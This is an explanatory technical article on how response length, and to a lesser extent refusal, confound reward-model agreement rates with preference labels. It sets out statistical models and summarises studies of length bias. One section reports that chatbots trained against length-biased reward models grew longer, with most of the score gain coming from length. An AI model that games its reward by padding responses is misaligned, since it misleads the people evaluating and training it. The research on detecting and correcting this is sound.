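# Length and refusal confounds in reward-model agreement with preference labels, and how to control for them

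## What an agreement rate measures, and how a surface feature can move it

A reward model is a language model adapted to score a response to a prompt with a single number. Developers mainly use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to favor responses that score high. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several drafts.

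A reward model's score stands in for a person's judgement, so the obvious test is to compare it with judgements already made. These come as preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one of which a labeller has marked as better. The labeller may be a person, who gives a human label, or a language model acting as judge, which gives an AI label. The agreement rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the labelled winner the higher score.

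A reward model can agree more often with one group of labellers than with another for reasons other than shared values. Suppose it agrees with one group on 70% of pairs and with another on 60%. The gap may mean that the reward model's scores better reflect what the first group cares about. But it could also arise because the reward model and the first group both tend to rate long responses higher, or both rate a certain way of refusing lower, or because the first group happened to label easier prompts.

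### From labels to scores

Reward models learn from preference pairs too. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts for testing reward models, give the standard recipe, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller picks y₁ over y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

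The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a margin of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a margin of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−margin)), where the margin is the preferred response's score minus the other's.

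This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score changes no predicted preference (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*). So a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. The formula also doesn't restrict which features of the responses produce a margin. If labellers tend to pick the longer response, a model lowers its loss by scoring longer responses higher, whatever the labellers' reasons were.

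### Computing the rate

The calculation is short. Given a list of pairs with known winners, and a function that returns the reward model's score:

```
agree = longer = 0
for prompt, winner, loser in pairs:
    margin  = score(prompt, winner) - score(prompt, loser)
    agree  += margin > 0
    longer += n_tokens(winner) > n_tokens(loser)

print(agree / len(pairs), longer / len(pairs))
```

The first number printed is the agreement rate. The second is the length-only baseline, which is the agreement rate of a rule that always picks the longer response. Pairs of equal length count against the rule here; if there are many, counting half of them as agreements is fairer. The baseline takes one extra line to compute, and an agreement rate is hard to interpret without it.

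Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a newsletter article by the maintainers of the RewardBench software, describes a single command that takes a model name and a dataset name and returns the agreement rate. A user ran that command three times on the same model and data, changing only how many pairs the computer processed at once, and got 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%. The maintainers traced the variation to truncated inputs, a wrong conversation template and small numerical differences inside the models. After their fixes, a strong model's agreement rate still varied between 76.4% and 77.6% on 985 pairs, and an older model's between 59.0% and 60.0%. They considered an error of 1–3% unavoidable.

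An agreement rate also has sampling error. With 985 pairs and a rate near 76%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a 95% interval extends nearly 3 points either way. Sampling error alone could explain a two-point gap between rates from two datasets of that size.

The rate also doesn't reflect the size of the margin, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5. In the Interconnects runs, the strong model's average margin was 2.6 and the older model's was 0.8. The maintainers suspect, plausibly, that numerical noise can flip a model's choices more easily when its margins are small.

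Some benchmarks calculate the same rate using correct answers instead of preference labels. Malik and colleagues distinguish tests in which one response is verifiably correct from tests in which the winner is the response a person or language model preferred. They based their benchmark on correctness because preferences are subjective. The reward model chooses among four responses, so guessing earns 25% instead of the 50% it would earn on pairs. A score of 60% can therefore be mediocre on pairs but decent on sets of four.

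Surface features can affect agreement rates even when the labels are based on correctness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that in the original RewardBench, the winning answers to mathematics prompts appeared in a typeset box, while the losing ones followed a plain "Answer" heading. A rule that checked only for the box could pick the winner without evaluating the mathematics.

### The noise ceiling

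Even an ideal model cannot reach 100% agreement, because labellers disagree with one another. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), a study of how people judge resemblance between faces, explains that a model makes one prediction for everyone and so cannot match people who give different answers. The highest agreement attainable given this disagreement is called the noise ceiling.

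A simple model turns disagreement into a ceiling. Suppose each pair has one truly better response, and each labeller marks the wrong one with probability ε, independently of the others. Two labellers then disagree exactly when one of them slips and the other does not, the identity that *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) uses for noisy annotators in general. Their agreement is A = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). A reward model that always scores the better response higher matches a single label with probability 1 − ε, and solving for that gives

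ceiling = ( 1 + √(2A − 1) ) / 2.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, people compared chatbot responses that drew on their personal history with responses that did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again and chose the same response 68% of the time. With A = 0.68, the slip rate is 20% and the ceiling is 80%. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had called strong but only 58.6% of those they had called slight. With only 75 repeated comparisons, the 68% figure is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, and the test measures only how much a person's own choices vary.

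Published figures for agreement between different people are similar. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the consistency of human preference labels at 60–75% across earlier datasets, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions. The formula gives ceilings of 72% for A = 60%, 84% for 73% and 86% for 76%. The reward model trained in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reaches 72.8% on strong preferences, whose repeat rate implies a ceiling near 85%, so it is closer to the best achievable score than the raw number suggests.

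However, annotators make more errors on some pairs than on others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators whose chance of a correct label is σ(β·Δr), where Δr is the true difference in quality and β is how careful the annotator is. Most of the errors then occur on pairs of similar quality. When the error rate varies like this, the square-root formula overstates the ceiling, so its result should be treated as an upper limit.

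Random errors in the test labels also pull every agreement rate towards 50%. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a reward model that finds the better response 90% of the time agrees with only 74% of them. Noise in the training labels does less harm. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that reward-model performance was largely unaffected until 30–40% of the labels had been flipped.

The highest achievable agreement rate also depends on what the judge is compared with. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people comparing the persuasiveness of arguments agreed 56% of the time, yet an AI judge matched the majority vote 72% of the time. A majority vote is easier to predict than one person's choice because it averages out individual errors.

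Ceilings on agreement are easy to get wrong in practice. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports two, based on panels of five professional designers who compared AI-generated graphics. The first, 74.1%, is the average share of a panel that sides with its own majority. The paper describes this as the accuracy of one designer against the other four. The second, 76.7%, is the score of a predictor that is right whenever the panel split 5–0 or 4–1 and guesses on the 3–2 splits.

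But the 74.1% counts each designer's own vote in the majority. Five people voting by coin toss would average 69% on that measure. If each designer is compared only with the other four, and a 2–2 tie counts as half, the published vote shares give about 60%. The face-similarity study has the same issue and reports both versions, with the participant's own answers included in the average for the upper bound and excluded for the lower.

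Two labellers may disagree because they want different things, even if each is consistent. The ceiling formula counts all of that disagreement as error, so the word "noise" can be misleading.

### Confounders, mediators and strata

A confounder is a feature that influences or predicts both of the things being compared and so creates a correlation between them. Ice-cream sales and sunburn rise together because hot weather drives both. Length can be a confounder when preference labels are compared with reward scores. If a labeller tends to pick longer responses out of habit, and a reward model scores longer responses higher for a different reason, the two will agree more often than shared values would explain.

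A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. For example, regular exercise lowers blood pressure partly by lowering weight, so comparing only people of equal weight misses that part of the benefit. Length can also be a mediator. A labeller may value completeness, and an answer that includes a safety warning the other answer lacks is longer as a result. Holding length equal means comparing that answer with another that uses the same number of words for something else, which removes part of what the labeller valued from the comparison.

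Length in a preference dataset is usually part nuisance and part by-product of content that improves the response, in proportions nobody knows beforehand. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on length bias in reward models, includes a causal diagram that treats length as a nuisance that distorts the learned reward. In that diagram, length is correlated with the real causes of preference, perhaps because annotators lean towards longer text. This is accurate for padding, but not when a response is longer because it includes a necessary step in a proof, since that step makes the response better.

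Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example with a further complication, in which the confounder is the user and response length varies with the user. Medical experts ask about niche topics and receive long, technical responses, and they also like detail more than lay users do.

A stratum is a group of cases that share chosen features. For example, comparing two hospitals' death rates is fairer within strata of patients of similar age and illness than across all patients. For preference pairs, a stratum might contain the pairs in which neither response refuses and the lengths differ by less than 10%. Length can explain little of the agreement within that stratum. Comparing within strata requires overlap, meaning that every kind of pair must occur in every group under comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that responses that are both complete and succinct are rare, so a dataset may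 contain almost no pairs that could distinguish a preference for completeness from a preference for succinctness.

They also ran an experiment showing that an ordinary agreement rate reflects little of this. They relabelled pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by a known rule that gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. Then they trained reward models on sets in which the two qualities were more or less correlated. The models agreed with fresh labels of the same kind 69.3% of the time when trained with no correlation, and 67.6% when trained with a correlation of 0.9. On test pairs where the correlation ran the other way, the figures were 64.5% and 57.8%. The models had learned something other than the rule, but agreement on the ordinary test set fell by only 1.7 points.

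### Two judges who share only a length habit

How much agreement can length produce by itself? Take two judges, one of them the labeller and the other the reward model. The labeller picks the longer response with probability a, the reward model with probability b, and apart from that their choices have nothing to do with each other. They agree when both pick the longer response or both pick the shorter:

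agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1/2 + 2(a − 1/2)(b − 1/2).

The right-hand form is easier to read. Each judge contributes a distance from indifference, and the two distances multiply.

If the labeller picks the longer response 60% of the time (a = 0.6) and the reward model does so 80% of the time (b = 0.8), length alone produces 56% agreement, six points above chance. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the reward model favours shorter responses and agreement falls to 46%. With a = b = 0.9, agreement is 82%, high enough to make the reward model look excellent even though the two judges have only a length preference in common. Length therefore adds little when either preference is weak, even if the other is strong. Setting b = 1 gives the length-only baseline, which always picks the longer response and so agrees with the labeller at rate a. When a = 0.6, length alone cannot produce more than 60% agreement,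 however strong the reward model's length preference is.

The same formula applies to any yes-or-no feature. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the feature is whether a response used the person's history. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the response with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, a = 0.48. The study's automatic evaluators picked the memory response much more often than the users did, but this habit alone could not raise their agreement above chance, because an evaluator that always picked the memory response would agree with the users 48% of the time. The same rule would score 34% on pairs written by Gemini-3.1-Pro and 57% on pairs written by Claude-Opus-5, so its effect on agreement depends on which model wrote the responses.

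The formula treats a and b as the same for every pair, so it can miss length effects that vary by prompt type. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that the best degree of conciseness differs between summarising and creative writing. In an extreme case, with equal numbers of summaries and stories, both judges pick the shorter response 90% of the time on summaries and the longer one 90% of the time on stories. Over the whole dataset, each judge picks the longer response half the time, so a = b = 0.5 and the formula predicts 50% agreement. Actual agreement is 82%, all of it due to length. An overall length skew of zero therefore doesn't rule out a length effect, which is one reason to look within strata and to keep track of how prompt types are weighted.

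### What Cohen's kappa corrects, and what it leaves in

Statisticians have a standard correction for agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected of two judges who choose independently, each at their own usual rates:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than independence would give, and 1 means perfect agreement. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used kappa to test whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. Two observers who are each right most of the time will often agree by chance, so raw overlap reveals little about whether they make the same mistakes. Their expected overlap is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. This is the length-habit formula with accuracy in place of length. After the correction for chance,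 the networks were highly consistent with one another but little above chance with people.

For preference pairs, κ depends on the categories used to record the choices, so a kappa reported without them is not much use. Suppose an analyst records each choice as "response A" or "response B", with the order shuffled. Each judge then picks A about half the time, so p_e is 50% and κ is 2p_o − 1, a rescaled agreement rate that still includes any agreement due to a shared length habit. If the analyst instead records each choice as "longer" or "shorter", p_e becomes ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and κ corrects for the agreement expected from the judges' overall length habits. For the same choices by the two judges with a = b = 0.9 who share nothing else, κ is 0.64 under A/B coding and 0 under longer/shorter coding.

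*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples, each a choice between the output of a newly trained model and that of a reference model. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time (κ = 0.44), and Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed 73.9% of the time (κ = 0.27). These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Because the categories were the two competing models, Gemini-2.5-Pro probably chose the model the experts favoured overall more often than GPT-5-Thinking did, which raised the agreement expected by chance. With only 100 samples, this evidence is suggestive at best. The paper reports an uncertainty of about 0.2 in κ for the AI judges' combined vote.

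Kappa cannot reach 1 when two judges have different rates. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the upper bound (1 − d)² / (1 + d²), where d is the gap between the rates. Two judges with different rates reach that bound only if the rates average one half; otherwise the limit is lower. If a labeller picks the longer response 60% of the time and a reward model does so 80% of the time, they can agree on at most 80% of pairs, against 56% by chance, so their kappa under longer/shorter coding is at most 0.24/0.44, or about 0.55. A low kappa may therefore reflect only a difference in how often the judges pick the longer response. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that the measure is undefined for two classifiers that never err, because the formula divides by zero. The same happens with two judges who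 always pick the longer response. Kappa also uses one overall rate per judge, so the pair of judges who pick shorter summaries and longer stories would still score 0.64 under longer/shorter coding, entirely because of length.

### Adding values to the model

So far the two judges have had no values to share. To put values in, let each judge choose by the sign of a score gap, the judge's own score for one response minus the score for the other:

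score gap of judge i = Vᵢ + λᵢ·L.

The value term V covers everything that affects a judge's preference apart from length. L is the length gap between the two responses, and λ is how strongly the judge favors longer responses, with negative values for a judge that favors shorter ones. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two judges' value terms, and let V₁, V₂ and L each be normally distributed with mean zero and unit variance, with L independent of both value terms. The correlation between V₁ and V₂ is r, which is 1 when the judges value the same things and 0 when their values are unrelated.

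The covariance of the two score gaps is r + λ₁λ₂, because the only shared ingredients are the correlated values and the common length gap. Their variances are 1 + λ₁² and 1 + λ₂². So the score gaps correlate at

ρ = (r + λ₁λ₂) / √( (1 + λ₁²)(1 + λ₂²) ).

The judges agree when both gaps have the same sign. One can picture two normal variables with correlation ρ as the shadows of a round cloud of points on two lines that meet at an angle θ, with cos θ = ρ. The signs differ for points in two opposite wedges, which together hold a share θ/π of the cloud. Hence

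agreement = 1 − θ/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Value correlation r | λ₁ | λ₂ | ρ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 77.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 61.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.25 | 42.0% |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50.0% |

The top two rows show the main problem. Judges with unrelated values and a common length habit agree 66.7% of the time, and so do judges with substantially shared values and no length habit. Adding more pairs won't distinguish the two cases by agreement rate alone. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that similar output is necessary but never sufficient for a similar strategy.

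In the lower rows, the judges have opposite length preferences, which lowers their agreement. When one judge favors longer responses and the other favors shorter ones equally strongly, agreement between judges whose values correlate at 0.5 falls to 42%, which is below chance. Judges with identical values but opposite length preferences agree half the time, the same rate as two unrelated judges.

At λ = 1, a judge picks the longer response in 75% of pairs. When both judges do so (a = b = 0.75), the simple formula gives 62.5% agreement and the model gives 66.7%. The model's figure is higher because length affects its judges more when the length gap is larger, so both judges favor the longer response most strongly on the same pairs. The same effect is larger in the summaries-and-stories case.

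The earlier conclusion about weak and strong skews still holds. If both judges pick the longer response 60% of the time and r = 0.5, agreement rises from 66.7% to 68.5%. If both pick it 90% of the time, agreement is 90.1% with r = 0.5 and 86.0% with r = 0. A strong shared preference for longer responses therefore raises the agreement rate and shrinks the difference between judges with related values and judges with unrelated ones, here to about four points.

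The model has several limitations. It assumes that length is independent of values, which rules out length as a mediator. If thorough responses are longer and a judge values thoroughness, extra terms enter ρ, and the contributions of values and length no longer separate cleanly. The model also gives each judge one λ for all prompts and lets the effect of length grow without limit, whereas real labellers may like some elaboration and then tire of it. It has no separate term for labelling errors, so careless labelling lowers r and looks the same as a difference in values. Refusal is mostly binary, so a normal distribution describes it poorly. Finally, λ is a free input here, and its size for actual labellers and reward models has to be measured.

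## How response length enters labels and reward scores

Labellers choose the longer of two responses somewhat more often than the shorter one. A reward model trained on their choices can learn this tendency and apply it more consistently than they did. Whether this raises or lowers its agreement with the labels in a test set depends on how strongly that set's labellers favoured longer or shorter responses.

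### How often the longer response wins

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 16,038 response pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that uses only length, agreed with 59.8% of the votes, excluding ties. Agreement varied little by type of prompt: 57.1% for instruction-following, 57.5% for mathematics and 61.4% for code.

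Of thirteen trained reward models given the same test, five agreed with the votes less often than the length rule did, one of them by only half a point. The best model agreed with 66.6% of the votes. A score of 60% on these votes is therefore no evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length, though it may have learned a good deal. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with only 56.6% of the votes, but the ranking of the 20 competing chatbots based on its scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.34 for the length rule's ranking.

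Length predicts correctness much less well than it predicts votes. Frick and colleagues built pairs of responses from the same chatbot, one verifiably correct and the other wrong. The length rule picked the correct response 48% of the time on general knowledge, 50% on mathematics and 31% on short Python programming tasks. The shorter response was therefore usually correct on the programming tasks, whereas Arena voters favored the longer response on code. The prompts differ, and voters may value an explanation that an automatic test of the code doesn't measure. Even so, a reward model trained on such votes might learn to score the wrong program higher.

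The labels in other training sets have a similar skew. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the length-only baseline on three of them. In WebGPT, which contains 19,600 comparisons of long answers to questions, labelled by people, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. In Stack, which takes its labels from upvotes on technical questions, the longer answer won 59.6% of the time. In RLCD, a language model wrote one response under instructions to be helpful and the other under instructions to be unhelpful, and the first was automatically labelled the winner. The longer response won 63.1% of those pairs.

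Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, surveyed 14 widely used preference datasets and found that preferred responses were generally longer than rejected ones. They attribute this to human labellers who like detail. But the datasets are not all independent samples of human preference. Two are cleaned versions of UltraFeedback, a reward model labelled another, and in a fourth the preferred responses are replacements written by GPT-4. A difference in typical length is also less informative than the length-only baseline, because a few pairs with very large length gaps can produce it.

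### Length, information and desirability

Whether length is a confounder or a mediator depends on why labellers prefer longer responses. Hu and colleagues split a judge's view of a response's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers what makes a response acceptable regardless of length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the response given the instruction, which they estimate using conditional entropy. They assume that quality rises with the sum of the two, and that length affects a judge's choice mainly through information mass.

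They tested this by having GPT-4 answer the same instructions in different styles and judge each answer against its own ordinary answer. A win rate of 50% means that the style makes no difference. Answers written to be detailed won 65.8% of comparisons, and answers written to be concise won 16.0%. Repeating an ordinary answer three times, which triples its length without adding information, gave a win rate below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also won less than half the time, as did biased, illogical and toxic answers with about as much measured information as the ordinary ones.

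The copying test is good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't reward length as such. It is weaker evidence about the padding chatbots produce, because a text pasted three times is easier to spot than a paragraph that restates the question in new words. The entropy measure also rises steadily with word count in ordinary answers, so information and length are nearly the same variable, and the experiments separate them only in artificial cases.

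Comparing answers of similar length gives a rough idea of how much length matters to people. In a study by Hu and colleagues, 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry preferred the concise answers to the ordinary ones 10.8% of the time. When both answers came from the same 200-word length band, the concise answers won 29.6% of the time. Matching on length removed about half of their shortfall from 50%. The rest may reflect what the concise answers left out, but length may also contribute, because one answer in the 0–200 word band can still be several times as long as another.

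### How a weak habit becomes a strong one

Suppose a reward model could predict the WebGPT labels only from which response is longer. It would minimise its loss by scoring the longer response higher by a margin of ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. That margin gives the longer response a 55.7% chance of winning, which matches how often it wins in the labels. But an agreement rate counts only the sign of the margin, so the model would be counted as choosing the longer response in every pair, even though the labels choose it in only about 56% of them.

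Real reward models also learn things other than length, so a small bonus for length decides only the pairs that are otherwise close. The less a model has learned about quality, the more its choices should follow length. Singhal and colleagues' results on three datasets fit this account. They trained a reward model on each dataset, had a chatbot write eight responses to each prompt, and measured the correlation between length and score within each set of eight. If scores and lengths are roughly normal, the arcsine formula from the previous section converts that correlation into the share of pairs in which the model prefers the longer response.

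| Dataset | Longer response wins the label | Reward model's agreement rate | Correlation of score with length | Reward model prefers the longer (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 76% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 69% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73% |

In all three datasets, length bias is stronger in the reward model than in the labels. The increase is largest for WebGPT, where the labels were least skewed by length and the model learned least about them. Three datasets is a small sample, and the comparison is only approximate because the correlations come from newly written responses, while the labels belong to the original pairs.

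This is hard to detect from agreement rates. For two judges who share only the length preferences in the table, the formula gives agreement of 53% on WebGPT, 54% on Stack and 56% on RLCD. These rates are only slightly above chance because the labels correlate only weakly with length.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked the margins on individual training pairs. Most stayed close to zero throughout training, meaning the model scored the two responses almost equally. In most pairs with large positive margins, the labeller had preferred the longer response. The overwhelming majority of pairs with large negative margins were ones where the model scored the longer response higher but the labeller had preferred the shorter.

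One remedy is to balance the training data by discarding pairs until, for every size of length gap, the longer response wins as often as it loses. On WebGPT, this reduced the correlation with length from 0.72 to −0.13 and the agreement rate from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and the agreement rate from 70% to 61.9%, which is still well above chance, so the model could use features other than length. On RLCD, balancing had little effect and left a correlation of 0.62, possibly because helpful content and length go together in that dataset, so a model that learns to recognise the content still scores longer responses higher.

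A second remedy worked better on this count. Singhal and colleagues trained the model to reward relevance by adding artificial pairs in which a prompt's losing response is preferred to a response written for a different prompt. On RLCD, the correlation with length dropped from 0.67 to 0.43 while the agreement rate stayed at 80%. Two reward models with the same agreement rate can therefore differ a lot in how much they depend on length.

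Shen and colleagues, whose causal diagram treats length as a nuisance, reported the same pattern in the same year. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, scored 4,000 chatbot outputs with it and plotted the scores against the logarithm of length. Scores rose with length, a correlation they call strong. Their remedy, a product of experts, trains two reward models together on their combined score. The second model is small, learns fast and gets inputs with random noise added, so it can learn little besides crude features like length. They then discard it and keep the main model, which is less likely to have learned those features.

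When a reward model scores longer responses higher, reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write longer responses. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens with the WebGPT reward model, from 203 to 257 with Stack's and from 59 to 94 with RLCD's. They sorted responses into 20-token length bands and measured how much of the rise in score remained within bands. The share was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, so nearly all of the WebGPT chatbot's gain in reward score came from longer responses.

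### Models that penalise length

Developers responded by curating their training data to counter length bias, and some later reward models now favor shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. They had a language model solve each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same language model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version.

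| Reward model | Prefers concise correct to incorrect | Prefers verbose correct to incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, cannot distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they are about equally long, and appears accurate only when the correct one is longer. The four newer models are far more reliable, but all of them do worse when the correct solution is longer. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy drops by 25 points in that case, to near chance.

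It is reasonable to dislike padding, and a rewrite that stretches a solution to nearly three times its length is mostly padding. Preferring a wrong answer for that reason is harder to defend, and Fein and colleagues judge the reward models by that standard. The rewrites might also have introduced mistakes, in which case the models were right to mark them down, but a follow-up test makes that unlikely as the main cause. Fein and colleagues compared a model's internal activations on verbose and concise correct solutions, used the average difference as a direction representing verbosity, and removed that component before the model computed its score. AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its rate on concise ones barely changed. Removing a verbosity direction should not make faulty arithmetic look correct. The same operation lowered DeBERTa's rate from 83.7%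 to 46.6%, so its earlier success had depended on length.

The test covers only mathematics and has no verbose incorrect solutions, so it cannot measure how often these models would reject a wrong answer just for being long. The direction of a model's length bias still strongly affects agreement rates. A reward model that penalises length will disagree with labellers who reward it, even where the two otherwise favour the same qualities. An older model may agree with those labellers because it also rewards length, which is an equally poor reason.

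### AI judges and reward models on the same votes

The Chatbot Arena test includes a way to see both effects. Frick and colleagues report agreement separately for pairs that the shorter response won. If those make up about 40% of all pairs, as the length-only baseline suggests, then the share of pairs in which a judge picks the longer response is

picks longer = A + 0.4 × (1 − 2S),

where A is the agreement rate on all pairs and S is the rate on the pairs a shorter response won. Voters themselves picked the longer response about 60% of the time. The language models in the table acted as judges under instructions borrowed from one of two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.

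| Judge | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement where the shorter won | Picks the longer (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B (reward model) | 62.9% | 39.2% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval instructions | 65.3% | 45.4% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard instructions | 67.7% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard instructions | 67.3% | 52.3% | 65% |
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 66.6% | 55.8% | 62% |
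| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Arena-Hard instructions | 65.7% | 59.9% | 58% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (reward model) | 59.3% | 62.7% | 49% |

Starling-RM-34B's overall agreement rate is nearly four points higher than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's, but its rate is 23 points lower on pairs where the shorter response won. By this estimate, Nemotron's scores do not depend on length, while Starling's favor longer responses even more than the voters do, which raises its overall agreement. Using overall agreement to measure shared values would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order, or at least for the wrong reason.

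Length bias only partly explains a low agreement rate on pairs where the shorter response won. If longer responses are better more often than not, votes for shorter responses are more likely to be mistakes than votes for longer ones, and a perfect judge would disagree with those mistakes. Comparing judges' rates is therefore more informative than looking at any single rate.

Most of these AI judges, all from 2024, pick the longer response more often than the voters do. The length preference in their labels depends on both the model and the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with the voters differs by seven points between its two sets of instructions on pairs where the shorter response won, but by only two points overall.

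AI judges don't always favor longer answers more than people do. In the human study by Hu and colleagues, people gave GPT-4's detailed answers a win rate of 61.6% and its concise answers 10.8%, a gap of 51 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were 65.8% and 16.0%, a gap of 50. The human and GPT-4 gaps were also almost equal for answers by Llama 3 70B, and for answers by Qwen1.5 72B the human gap was larger, at 36 points against 30. The people in this study were technology professionals judging answers that differed greatly in length, whereas Arena voters see whatever two chatbots write. GPT-4 can still favor a longer answer in individual cases where people don't. For a question about whether a tweet was offensive, it preferred an answer of several hundred words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

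If an AI judge favours longer responses, its evaluations can also hide the same bias in a reward model. Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that scored only closeness to a target length, and trained chatbots on it. A simulated panel of AI judges preferred the results to the original chatbot's responses 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For chatbots trained with real reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. A possible preference for longer text on the panel's part cannot fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight drafts from the original chatbot gave even longer responses on WebGPT and RLCD, and those won only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training for length, while penalising departures from the original chatbot's style, pushes the chatbot towards more descriptive answers. That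 would be another case where longer responses contain more information.

### Choosing a measure of length

The length-only baseline depends only on which response is longer, so its score is the same whether the length gap is a difference or a log ratio. Changing the unit of length can change the score, because one response can be longer by one reasonable count and shorter by another. Code and tables use many tokens per word, and counting words by the spaces between them fails for Chinese, the second most common language among the Arena votes. In the Arena results, NaiveVerbosityModel scores 6.1% on pairs that the shorter response won, although a rule that always picks the longer response should score 0%, perhaps because length was measured differently for the rule and the subset.

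When the size of the length gap matters, it also matters whether the gap is measured as a difference or a log ratio. Responses of 100 and 50 tokens have the same difference as responses of 550 and 500, but the log ratios are 0.69 and 0.10. Data from Hu and colleagues suggest which scale is closer to a judge's behavior. They had GPT-4 answer the same instructions in five length bands and compared each band with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which average 364 words. The last two columns of the table below convert the change in win rate to log-odds, the scale of reward margins, on which a rise of 1 takes a win rate from 50% to 73%.

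| Change in average length | Change in win rate | Log-odds per 100 extra words | Log-odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 to 355 words | 20.7% to 47.3% | +0.59 | +0.96 |
| 355 to 541 words | 47.3% to 62.6% | +0.33 | +1.02 |
| 541 to 708 words | 62.6% to 71.2% | +0.23 | +1.00 |
| 708 to 913 words | 71.2% to 67.0% | −0.10 | −0.54 |

Up to about 700 words, each doubling of length adds close to 1 to the log-odds, whatever the starting length, while the effect of 100 extra words shrinks by more than half. Controlling for the difference in words would therefore remove too little of the length effect among short responses and too much among long ones. Beyond 700 words the effect reverses, and a straight line cannot capture that on either scale. These results come from one judge comparing one chatbot's answers, so the slope of 1 should not be applied to other data. The general shape is plausible,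 though. All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tried scored concise answers lowest and detailed ones highest, and for nine of them the step from concise to ordinary was larger than the step from ordinary to detailed.

The same problem affects any rule for calling two responses "equally long". A 20-token band is 8% of the average response length in Stack but 44% in RLCD, where it permits large relative differences.

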